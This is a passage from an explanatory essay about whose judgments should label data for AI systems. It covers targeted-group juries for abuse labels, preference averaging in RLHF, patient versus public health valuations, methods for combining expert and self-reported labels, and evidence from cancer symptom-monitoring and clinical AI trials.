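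| Whose votes count | Joke: share calling it abusive | Friend's teasing: share calling it abusive |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 people equally | 35% | 65% |
| Only the targeted group | 80% | 20% |
| Jury with 4 of 12 seats for the group | 47% | 53% |
| Jury with 5 of 12 seats for the group | 51% | 49% |

The majority allows the joke and removes the teasing, while the targeted group would do the opposite, so giving the group more weight doesn't always make a system stricter. Goyal and colleagues cite a real case where harmless speech, like the teasing, was misjudged: a widely used classifier was more likely to rate harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists.

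In the example, moving a single jury seat from one group to the other reverses both decisions, and nothing in the ratings shows whether four or five seats is the right number. If the developer wants to predict whether the message hurt people like the colleague, it needs only the targeted group's figure, not a jury. A jury makes sense when the question is what a community should tolerate. In either case, the developer should store the two groups' percentages separately, so that a later change of policy doesn't require new labels.

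An ordinary reward model averages raters' preferences and has no setting for how much each group counts. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters, split equally among those who prefer short, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted one group's choices 56% of the time and the other two groups' only 40% to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Training separate models for clusters of similar raters raised overall accuracy from 47% to 68%. Because the raters were simulated and their tastes were simple, the experiment shows only that averaging can fail this badly.

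### Who gets asked, and who is missing

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt to broaden the pool of people who rate language models. It recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses, and linked every rating to a profile of the rater. But people mostly rated answers in their own conversations, so if Kenyans and Americans give different scores, they may have different standards or may just have asked different questions.

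Newer collections fix some of these problems. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, then the largest open multilingual collection of preferences, in which several people respond to the same prompt and explain their choices in writing. The paper also notes that many language models give very similar answers. If both answers to a question about family duty assume that adults should put themselves first, a rater who disagrees can't express that by choosing either one. The researchers therefore deliberately generated answers that differed from one another.

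*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited far more people, 23,404, and balanced them by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, but only in Britain and the United States. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) collects more detailed judgments in each place. Three bilingual people who have lived there rate each answer, judging safety separately from cultural appropriateness.

Safety datasets still have large gaps in whom they ask. Saakyan and colleagues screened 1,062 records and found only eight that reported both raters' demographics and where the raters came from, and only three of these covered more than ten countries. Most of these projects also recruit through online work platforms, which leaves out children, people without internet access and most people who are too busy or too ill to do such work. People who left social media because they were abused there are probably missing too,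 although they may know the most about the effects of abuse. Fleisig and colleagues add that in countries where a group faces persecution, its members may not be safe identifying themselves to a researcher.

### Whose values count in health economics

Health economists have argued for decades about a similar choice. To compare treatments for different diseases, they put a value on each state of health, from 1 for full health to 0 for being dead. One method is to ask people how many years of life they would give up to be well. Someone who considers ten years with a bad knee as good as seven healthy years values that state at 0.7. Multiplying the value by the number of years spent in that state gives quality-adjusted life years, which health systems use to decide what to pay for.

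Patients and the general public often give different values for the same state of health. NICE, the agency that advises England's health service, generally asks patients to describe their health on a questionnaire and uses the public's values to turn those descriptions into numbers. Sweden's guidelines have preferred values from people who live with the condition.

Those who favor the public's values argue that taxpayers fund the care and anyone may fall ill, so the public can weigh diseases against each other without knowing which one they will get. Patients also have a reason to exaggerate how bad their own disease is if funding depends on it. Those who favor patients' values reply that healthy people are guessing what a disease is like, and often overlook how well people adapt (see above). Their opponents answer that a health system shouldn't withhold help from people because they have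 learned to cope.

Using patients' values doesn't always favor patients. Suppose the public values a year with a disability at 0.5 of a healthy year, and people who have the disability value it at 0.7. A cure that gives someone ten years of full health instead of ten with the disability gains 5 quality-adjusted years by the public's values but only 3 by the patients'. A drug that keeps a disabled person alive for ten more years gains 5 by the public's values and 7 by the patients'. So using patients' values makes the drug look more worthwhile but the cure less worthwhile.

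NICE's division of labor would also work for abusive messages. People like the colleague could report what a message did to them, and a broader group could decide how much distress justifies removing it. But the argument for letting the public decide is weaker here. Almost anyone can get arthritis, whereas most people voting on a racist joke will never be its target, and some may enjoy sending such jokes. That is a good reason to give the targeted group a guaranteed share of the second decision too.

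### Objections and replies

Asking one or two people to represent a group of millions can be tokenism. If 60% of a group would call a message abusive, a majority of three randomly chosen members will say so only 65% of the time, and a majority of 15 will say so 79% of the time. Developers should therefore ask more people about disputed messages, report how the answers split, and involve members of the group in writing the questions. Predicting a group's answers makes tokenism easier, because a company can claim to have consulted the group without speaking to anyone in it. Fleisig and colleagues want developers to use their model to find texts on which a community should have more say, not to replace asking people.

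Asking the people most exposed to abuse to rate it also gives them unpleasant work. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) note in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* that content moderation puts moderators' health and well-being at risk, and raters read some of the same material. The pay can also be low. Kumar and colleagues paid $1 for a task that took a median of 13 minutes, or about $4.60 an hour, when the US federal minimum wage is $7.25. Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, required at least the minimum wage, kept comments that software scored as likely to be toxic to about 30% of the total, and gave raters a chatroom for support.

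Another way to reduce the burden is to ask targeted groups only about messages on which they are likely to differ from others. Software isn't yet much help in finding those messages. The best model that Saakyan and colleagues tested scored 0.72 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.67 for flagging every item. Developers can also ask for less personal information. Fleisig and colleagues found that a rater's race, use of social media and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem predicted ratings about as well as a full demographic profile.

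People may also answer strategically. The man who sent the joke has a reason to call it harmless, and someone who wants to silence critics of a religion has a reason to call mild criticism toxic. Asking how much a message hurt separately from whether the platform should remove it helps. The two answers often differ, and 30% of Kumar and colleagues' participants would not have removed any of the comments they rated. Using the median also limits the effect of one exaggerated score. If five people score a message 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, changing one of the 2s to a 4 raises the average from 1.6 to 2 but leaves the median at 2. The drawback is that the median would also stay at 2 if the 4 came from someone who was sincerely distressed.

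As with pain ratings, an unusual opinion is not a good reason to discard a rater. Aroyo and colleagues did remove 19 of their 123 raters, but for signs of carelessness, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

Sometimes a message affects two groups in opposite ways. A survivor of abuse by a priest may post an angry comment about the Catholic Church that other survivors find a relief and many Catholics find hateful. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their method has more difficulty with texts that set groups against each other. Adding seats to a jury doesn't resolve the conflict, because the groups can still disagree about how many seats each should get. The developer can reduce the conflict by asking each group exactly what would harm it. If Catholics object to a slur in the comment and survivors want to be able to describe what happened, a rule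 against the slur may satisfy most people on both sides.

If the two groups really want incompatible things, someone has to choose between them. *Jury Learning* warns that a company could use a jury to avoid taking a position and to escape blame for the result. It recommends publishing who sits on the jury and letting outsiders try other combinations of jurors. Survivors and Catholics could then see how many seats each group had, and whether one more seat would have changed the decision.

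## Combining the sources and checking the choice against later outcomes

A developer who has labels from both experts and affected people can use one source or both. The table gives a short rule for each of the five main designs, where w and λ are weights that the developer sets.

| Design | Rule | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One source alone | Minimize (label − prediction)² over that source's labels | The source cannot know part of the target |
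| Weighted average | Label = w × self-report + (1 − w) × expert's label | The sources measure different things or hold opposite views |
| Separate predictions | Minimize (self-report − its prediction)² + λ × (expert's label − its prediction)² | Nobody has decided what to do when the predictions differ |
| Benefit within a limit | Maximize user-reported benefit while expert-rated harm stays at or below a limit | The limit covers only average harm, or the experts miss errors |
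| Routing | Send each question to the source with the smallest expected error | One question mixes several, or nobody knows how large the errors are |

### One source or an average

One source is enough when it is accurate and the other would mostly add error, as when a radiologist identifies a fracture on a clear scan. Both are needed when neither covers the whole target. A medical chatbot trained only on patients' ratings could learn to give wrong doses in a pleasant way, but pharmacists' ratings alone would not teach it which side effects people are willing to live with.

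Averaging works when both sources measure the same thing and their errors are unrelated. The best weight for each source is then proportional to 1 divided by the variance of its errors. If a patient's count of bad nights has an error variance of 1 and a nurse's count has an error variance of 4, the patient's count gets a weight of 0.8 and the nurse's gets 0.2. The average has an error variance of 0.8, slightly lower than that of the patient's count alone.

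When people hold opposite views, averaging their answers can produce a label that nobody agrees with. Suppose someone with chronic back pain asks how many days to stay off work during a flare-up. Five physiotherapists say 0, and five patients who have had flare-ups say 10. The average is 5, which all ten reject. But 5 scores best on squared error, the usual training measure, with a total of 250, compared with 500 for either 0 or 10. Changing the weights doesn't help. For example, giving the patients' answers a weight of 0.8 produces 8 days, which nobody recommended either.

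Majority votes can do the same across several questions. Here three people judge whether an answer is clear and whether it is safe, and would send it only if it is both:

| Rater | Clear? | Safe? | Send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pharmacist | Yes | No | No |
| Patient | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model trained on the bottom row learns that a clear, safe answer should be withheld, though none of the three believes this. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes a similar problem in hate-speech data, where majority voting can label one sentence as hateful and another with similar content as harmless.

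Developers can also let the training program set the weights. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value for each rater to the usual preference formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(trust × (score of A − score of B)))

If A leads by 2 points, a rater with a trust of 1 should choose A 88% of the time, one with a trust of 0 should choose at random, and one with a trust of −1 should choose A 12% of the time. The program estimates the scores and the trust values together. When a rater consistently disagrees with the emerging scores, their trust value turns negative and the program counts their choices in reverse.

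This makes sense for sabotage, and the method did well on simulated control tasks with deliberately misleading raters. But it needs reliable raters to outnumber misleading ones, and it can't distinguish sabotage from sincere disagreement by a minority. If seven physicians and three patients consistently want opposite things from an answer, the method could treat every answer the patients prefer as bad.

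### Separate predictions

A model can have one output for each source, so its answer about the flare-up is "physiotherapists would say 0, patients would say 10". The knee study's training formula had this form, adding radiologists' readings to patients' pain. *Dealing with Disagreements* reports that models with a separate output for each rater matched or beat ordinary models on seven subjective tasks. The spread between the outputs was also a better guide to where people would disagree than standard measures of a model's uncertainty.

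Giving each rater a separate output takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of raters, and each may have supplied only a few labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and makes predictions for each group. This worked better than majority labels or one model per rater. A developer who wants to compare patients with experts should still keep those two groups separate, because grouping by agreement could put a cautious patient in with the physicians.

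If one source is much smaller than the other, the model may predict its labels poorly. With 20,000 labels from experts and 200 from patients, for example, the shared part of the model will mostly learn what helps predict the experts' labels. Giving the patients' labels more weight helps somewhat, but it also makes the model more sensitive to errors in those 200 labels.

Predicting expert judgment and self-report separately only postpones the choice between them. Someone still has to decide what the assistant tells a person with a flare-up, whether by choosing a jury, setting a limit or asking the person what matters most to them.

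### Benefit within a limit on errors

With a limit, users' reports decide which answer is best, but only among answers that experts consider safe enough. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this idea to language models by training one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The language model is then trained to increase

helpfulness − λ × harm

and the program keeps adjusting λ, the price of harm. The price goes up while average harm is above the limit and comes down when it is below, so developers don't have to guess in advance how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth.

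Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, point out that when only the average safety score is limited, very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Suppose that scores above 0 mean an answer is unsafe, and a model gives one answer that scores −10 and another that scores +5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes although half its answers are unsafe. They instead count every negative score as 0, which raises the average to +2.5 because the very safe answer no longer offsets the unsafe one. They tried both rules on a model that met the limit on average while nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the ordinary limit did not make the model safer, while training with their rule reduced the number of unsafe answers.

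A model can also meet the limit in training by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore set aside some prompts for a final test and calculate a cautious estimate of average harm:

upper bound = average harm + t × SD / √(number of test answers)

For 95% confidence, t is about 1.65. If average harm is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 2, the upper bound with 400 test answers is −0.04, which is below a limit of 0, so the model passes. With 100 answers the bound is 0.13, so the program returns no model.

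The guarantee still covers only the average, so Peng and colleagues' objection applies. It also covers only the harm model's scores, and that model will miss whatever the raters missed. Chittepu and colleagues train the model only on comparisons between answers, which don't establish what score is acceptable, so a developer has to determine that separately. Peng and colleagues' data include a verdict on whether each answer is safe, which solves that problem.

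### Sending each question to the right person

Routing avoids many conflicts by never asking people what they can't know. The rule is to choose the source with the smallest expected squared error:

expected squared error = bias² + error variance / number of ratings

Suppose a husband's ratings of his wife's knee pain are 2 points too low on average and have an error variance of 1, while her own are half a point too high on average and have an error variance of 2. The average of ten of his ratings has an expected squared error of 4 + 0.1 = 4.1. A single rating of hers has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 2 = 2.25, so the developer should ask her.

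Routing each question to the right source is difficult because developers need to know each source's biases. Hosseini and colleagues describe earlier work that picks the most informative teacher for each question but assumes the developer already knows how reliable each teacher is. Nobody can measure the bias exactly for a felt experience, so developers have to route such questions partly by reasoning about who has access to the answer. Routing also fails on compound questions, such as "Is this dose right for me?", unless developers split them up first.

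### A plan for an assistant that answers people with chronic pain

The designs work best together. Suppose a company is building an assistant for people whose pain has lasted more than three months. It starts by stating the target: "Among answers with no serious medical error, the assistant will give the one after which pain interferes least with the person's daily life 12 weeks later." Interference is a better target here than intensity because someone may still hurt but be able to sleep and work again. Interference and intensity need separate questions. *Identification of meaningful individual-level change thresholds for worsening* describes a weekly survey of cancer patients that asked separately how often pain occurred, how severe it was and how much it interfered.

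The company recruits 1,100 people, and each sends a real question. The assistant drafts two answers that take different approaches. If both pass a safety check, the person receives one of them at random.

| Question | Who answers | Raters | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did pain interfere with your daily life in the past week, from 0 to 10? | The person who asked | 1 | Before the answer, then after 4 and 12 weeks |
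| How severe was the pain in the past week, from 0 to 10? | The person who asked | 1 | At the same times |
| Did the answer deal with what you asked? | The person who asked | 1 | At once |
| Could anything in the answer, or missing from it, cause serious harm? | Clinicians, including a pharmacist | 3 | Before the person receives it |
| Does the answer take the pain seriously? | Other people with chronic pain | 6 | Within a month, for a sample of 300 answers |
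| Did the person visit an emergency department? | Hospital records | – | After 12 weeks |

The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a common rule is

people per group = 16 × (SD / difference)²

If interference scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 and the company wants to detect a difference of half a point, it needs 400 people per group. If it recruits 1,100 people and loses a quarter of them by week 12, about 412 will remain in each group.

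Three clinicians check each draft because one would miss too much. If each overlooks a serious error one time in five, and their lapses are unrelated, all three will overlook it less than 1% of the time. The true figure will be higher, since people with similar training tend to miss the same errors. Using three clinicians also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, at least one of the three will flag 14% of them, so a fourth clinician has to review every flag.

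Raters judge by impression whether an answer takes pain seriously, so single ratings will be noisy. If one rating has a reliability of 0.3, about what the three psychiatrists reached for active listening, the average of six ratings has a reliability of 0.72.

Each clinician rechecks 50 answers after two weeks, and 100 of the recruits answer the interference question again two days after first answering it.

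Suppose a man writes that his back has hurt for two years and ibuprofen has almost stopped working, and asks whether to take more or go back to swimming. Both draft replies tell him to see a pharmacist before raising the dose. Draft A suggests swimming for ten minutes twice a week and building up slowly. Draft B suggests resting until the pain settles. The clinicians flag neither draft. The physiotherapist among them expects A to work better, but most of the people with chronic pain find B more understanding.

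The company wrote its rule for such conflicts before collecting any labels:

1. If people disagree about a medical fact, a specialist checks the evidence. Nobody receives the answer until that is done.
2. If they disagree about how the person feels, the person's report stands.
3. If they disagree about what will help, the random assignment decides after 12 weeks.
4. If they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, a panel with equal numbers of clinicians and people with chronic pain decides by a two-thirds majority. Without one, the stricter limit applies for six months and then the panel votes again.
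5. If a conflict about what will help is still open after 12 weeks, the assistant describes both options and their risks and lets the person choose. The company marks the label "unresolved" and leaves it out of training instead of averaging it.

The dispute over swimming falls under the third rule. Suppose interference drops by an average of 1.3 points among people who got answers like A and 0.7 points among those who got answers like B. With 412 people in each group, the 95% range for the 0.6-point difference is roughly 0.3 to 0.9, so A's approach works better on average. The assistant should still use B's tone.

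The company then trains a model to use a person's message, their starting score and the assistant's answer to predict interference at 12 weeks. A separate model, trained on the clinicians' flags, predicts serious errors. For each new message, the assistant drafts several answers, drops any with a high predicted risk of serious error and sends the remaining one with the lowest predicted interference. Before release, three clinicians check 600 new answers. If they find no serious errors, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors clinicians would catch is below about 0.5% (3 divided by 600).

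### Letting a later outcome decide

The emergency visits in the plan have a special use, because neither the clinicians nor the patients labeled them. If two sources disagree about people's condition today, whichever is better informed should also do better at predicting what happens to them. Suppose nurses and patients both rate the patients' pain, and the hospital counts how many in each group need emergency care within three months:

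| | Patient reports mild pain | Patient reports severe pain |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse rates it mild | 5% | 15% |
| Nurse rates it severe | 7% | 17% |

Among patients the nurse rated the same, those who reported severe pain were 10 percentage points more likely to need emergency care. A severe rating from the nurse added only 2 points when patients' own reports were the same. The patients' reports therefore predict this outcome much better, though the nurses' ratings may add a little information.

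A later outcome is a fair test of the two sources only if it is independent of both. The knee study's test against later pain was weaker in this respect because the same patients reported their pain both times, so any habit of over- or understating it would carry over. The outcome must also be relevant to the decision. For example, emergency visits are little help in deciding whose rating of a person's sleep to use.

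### What the cancer trials found

A more demanding test is whether acting on people's reports improves their outcomes. In *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring*, Basch, Deal and colleagues (2017) studied 766 people starting chemotherapy for metastatic cancer at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York between 2007 and 2011. They randomly assigned 441 of them to report 12 common symptoms through a website, at and between visits. A severe or worsening symptom triggered an email to the patient's nurse, and the oncologist received a summary at each visit. The other 325 received usual care, in which they discussed symptoms at appointments and could phone between them.

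Median survival was 31.2 months with online reporting and 26.0 months without it. After adjustment for age, cancer type and other traits, the death rate was 17% lower with online reporting (95% confidence interval, 1% to 30%). Nurses acted on 77% of alerts, for example by changing a dose or prescribing something for the symptom. Patients who reported online also stayed on chemotherapy longer, for an average of 8.2 months compared with 6.3, perhaps because they tolerated it better.

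The result is striking for a questionnaire, but it came from a single hospital, and the researchers didn't decide to analyze survival until after the trial had begun, though they did so before looking at the data. The result doesn't show that patients' reports are more accurate than clinicians' ratings, because patients in both groups told clinicians about their symptoms. The trial compared frequent questions and automatic alerts with waiting for patients to speak up, so some of the benefit could have come from the extra contact. To isolate the effect of who rates the symptoms, researchers would have to send nurses equally frequent alerts in both groups, based on patients' reports in one and clinicians' assessments in the other.

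A later, larger trial did not find the survival benefit. Basch, Schrag and colleagues (2025), in *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment*, assigned 52 American cancer practices to weekly online reporting or usual care and enrolled 1,191 patients. The death rates were almost identical, with a ratio of 0.99 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.17. A 1% to 17% reduction in the death rate would fit both trials, but the earlier 5-month gain now looks like an overestimate or a result that depended on that hospital at that time.

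The 2025 trial did find other benefits. Patients who reported online averaged 1.02 emergency visits in a year, compared with 1.30 for the others, and their physical function declined later, after a median of 12.6 months compared with 8.5. The emergency visits are the stronger evidence, because patients rated their own function and knew which kind of care they were getting, which may have influenced their answers.

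Other trials have not settled whether patient reporting improves survival. *Examining the Effectiveness of Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes in People With Cancer*, a review of 19 papers, includes one trial with a 7-month gain and another so small that its result is compatible with anything from a 93% lower death rate to one twice as high. The newest is a German trial of 924 women with metastatic breast cancer. According to Targeted Oncology's *Alert-Based ePRO Monitoring Reduces Fatigue in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2026), weekly reports with alerts reduced fatigue by more than the smallest difference that matters to patients, and 87.6% of the women were alive after a year, compared with 84.7% under usual care. The researchers warn against treating the survival figure as confirmed because they relied on clinics to report deaths without checking a registry, and they kept track of more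 women in the group that used the app.

The trials are good evidence that regular self-reports contain information clinicians can use to keep people out of the emergency department, but much weaker evidence that using these reports prolongs life.

### Why outcomes can mislead

Records usually show how a treatment turned out only for the people who received it. Suppose a model has identical information about 100 patients, and their doctors give 40 of them an injection for pain, and 28 of those 40 improve. The doctors chose well, using things they noticed in the room, and only 24 of the other 60 would have improved with the injection. If all 100 had received it, 52% would have improved, but a model trained on the records will predict 70%. Adding more records of the same kind won't correct this. Giving more weight to treated patients who resemble the untreated ones helps only if the records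 contain whatever the doctors noticed. When doctors are unsure whether to treat a patient, deciding at random for some of those patients is a better solution.

Past decisions also change the outcomes. In a hospital with symptom alerts, a patient might report severe vomiting, get a call from a nurse within the hour, and never need emergency care. A model trained on those records may learn that severe vomiting is harmless. If the hospital then uses the model to decide which alerts nurses can ignore, it will remove the care that made the symptom look harmless. Knee replacement is a flawed outcome measure for a related reason, because who gets one depends on access to surgeons as well as on the condition of the knee.

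Sometimes the outcome is too rare to settle anything. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes and decisions. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and measured quality in three ways:

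| Who judged | Result with AI compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Experts reading 2,000 records | Odds of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher |
| 826 patients rating their satisfaction | No difference |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% compared with 2.0%; odds 23% lower after adjustment for clinic and officer, but compatible with no effect |

Experts favored the AI, patients showed no preference, and the treatment outcome was too inconclusive to decide between them. Treatment failed for only about one patient in 50, and the researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. A panel of experts also decided which cases counted as failures, so the outcome was not fully independent of expert judgment. The experts' higher ratings may partly reflect better notes, because they judged the care from records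 that the AI had helped improve.

Some targets, such as how much a needle hurt or whether a chatbot ought to remind people that it is an AI, can't be checked against later outcomes. For the pain, developers have to rely on the person's report and on the checks of reliability and validity described earlier. Whether the chatbot should give the reminder is a decision for someone with the authority to make it.

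### Checks after training

Good accuracy on familiar data doesn't show that the developer chose the right labels, so the finished model needs tests that could embarrass it.

Developers should test the model at sites that supplied no training data and keep each site's results separate. In the Kenyan trial, the estimated effect favored the AI in 14 of 16 clinics. That consistency is mildly encouraging, but the estimate for each clinic was too uncertain to show that the tool worked there.

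Developers should also check errors by subgroup. For the pain assistant, the company would compare predicted and reported interference separately by age, sex, language and type of pain. In a group of 25 people whose prediction errors have an SD of 2.5, the average error is uncertain by about 1 point either way, so there could be a sizable bias even if the result looks fair. The company should recruit extra people from small groups for the test instead of reporting that it found no difference.

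Negative controls are targets that the model should not be able to predict, or outcomes that the treatment could not have affected. Predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays was a control of the first kind, and the network's success showed that it was relying on shortcuts. For the pain assistant, one control is pain interference in the week before people wrote in, which no answer can have changed. With 412 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of 0.5 points between the groups' scores for that week. Such a gap would suggest that the random assignment had failed or that different kinds of people had dropped out of each group. It also matters when these scores are collected. In the German breast cancer trial, researchers collected the starting scores after assigning the women to groups, so knowing their group could already have affected the women's answers.

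The most efficient way to compare two candidate models is to follow up on messages where they disagree. Suppose one model learned from patients and another from clinicians, and they recommend the same answer to 95% of messages. In a random sample of 1,000 messages, only the 50 or so disagreements would help show which model is better. If the company instead runs both models on 10,000 unlabeled messages, it will find about 500 disagreements. It can then follow up on 200 of them, randomly assigning each person to one model's answer. This gives four times as many informative cases as the random sample, with a fifth as many follow-ups.

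The sample should include some small disagreements as well as the largest, because the largest may come from messages that one of the models misread. A better result on these cases applies only to them. If the models disagree on 5% of users, and the better model's answers help an extra 10% of those users, switching to it helps an extra 0.5% of all users. That may still be worthwhile, particularly if the disagreements often involve the same kind of patient.

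### How often trials of medical AI ask patients

Most trials of medical AI could not run these comparisons, because they do not collect patients' own reports of their health. *The role of patient-reported outcome measures in trials of artificial intelligence* (Pearce, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2023) examined 627 trials listed on the main American registry up to September 2022. It still appears to be the latest count across all of medicine. Only 152 of the trials (24%) were designed to include any measure that patients or other participants fill in, even counting ratings of how easy the software was to use. Such a measure was a main outcome in 77 trials (12% of the total).

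The share was 49% for tools that help with treatment, but only 6% for tools that make diagnoses. It was 57% for muscle and joint conditions, where pain is often the reason people seek help, but that field had just 28 trials. Only two of the 627 trials tested an AI system that predicts what patients will report, as the pain-trained knee model does.

Pearce and colleagues found the practice becoming more common, and newer reviews of single fields show the same trend. In *Artificial intelligence and patient reported outcomes in ophthalmology*, Tran, Kandel and colleagues (2026) found 50 articles on AI in eye care that used patients' reports. The number of these articles rose quickly from 2020 to 2024, but only 14 of the 50 tested an intervention.

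Without such measures, a trial can succeed even if it doesn't show whether patients are better off. In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 randomized trials and classed 40 as positive, judging mainly by each trial's own chosen outcome. Those outcomes ranged from a questionnaire on disability from back pain to the number of growths doctors found during a colonoscopy. The reviewers did not count how many of the outcomes were reported by patients.
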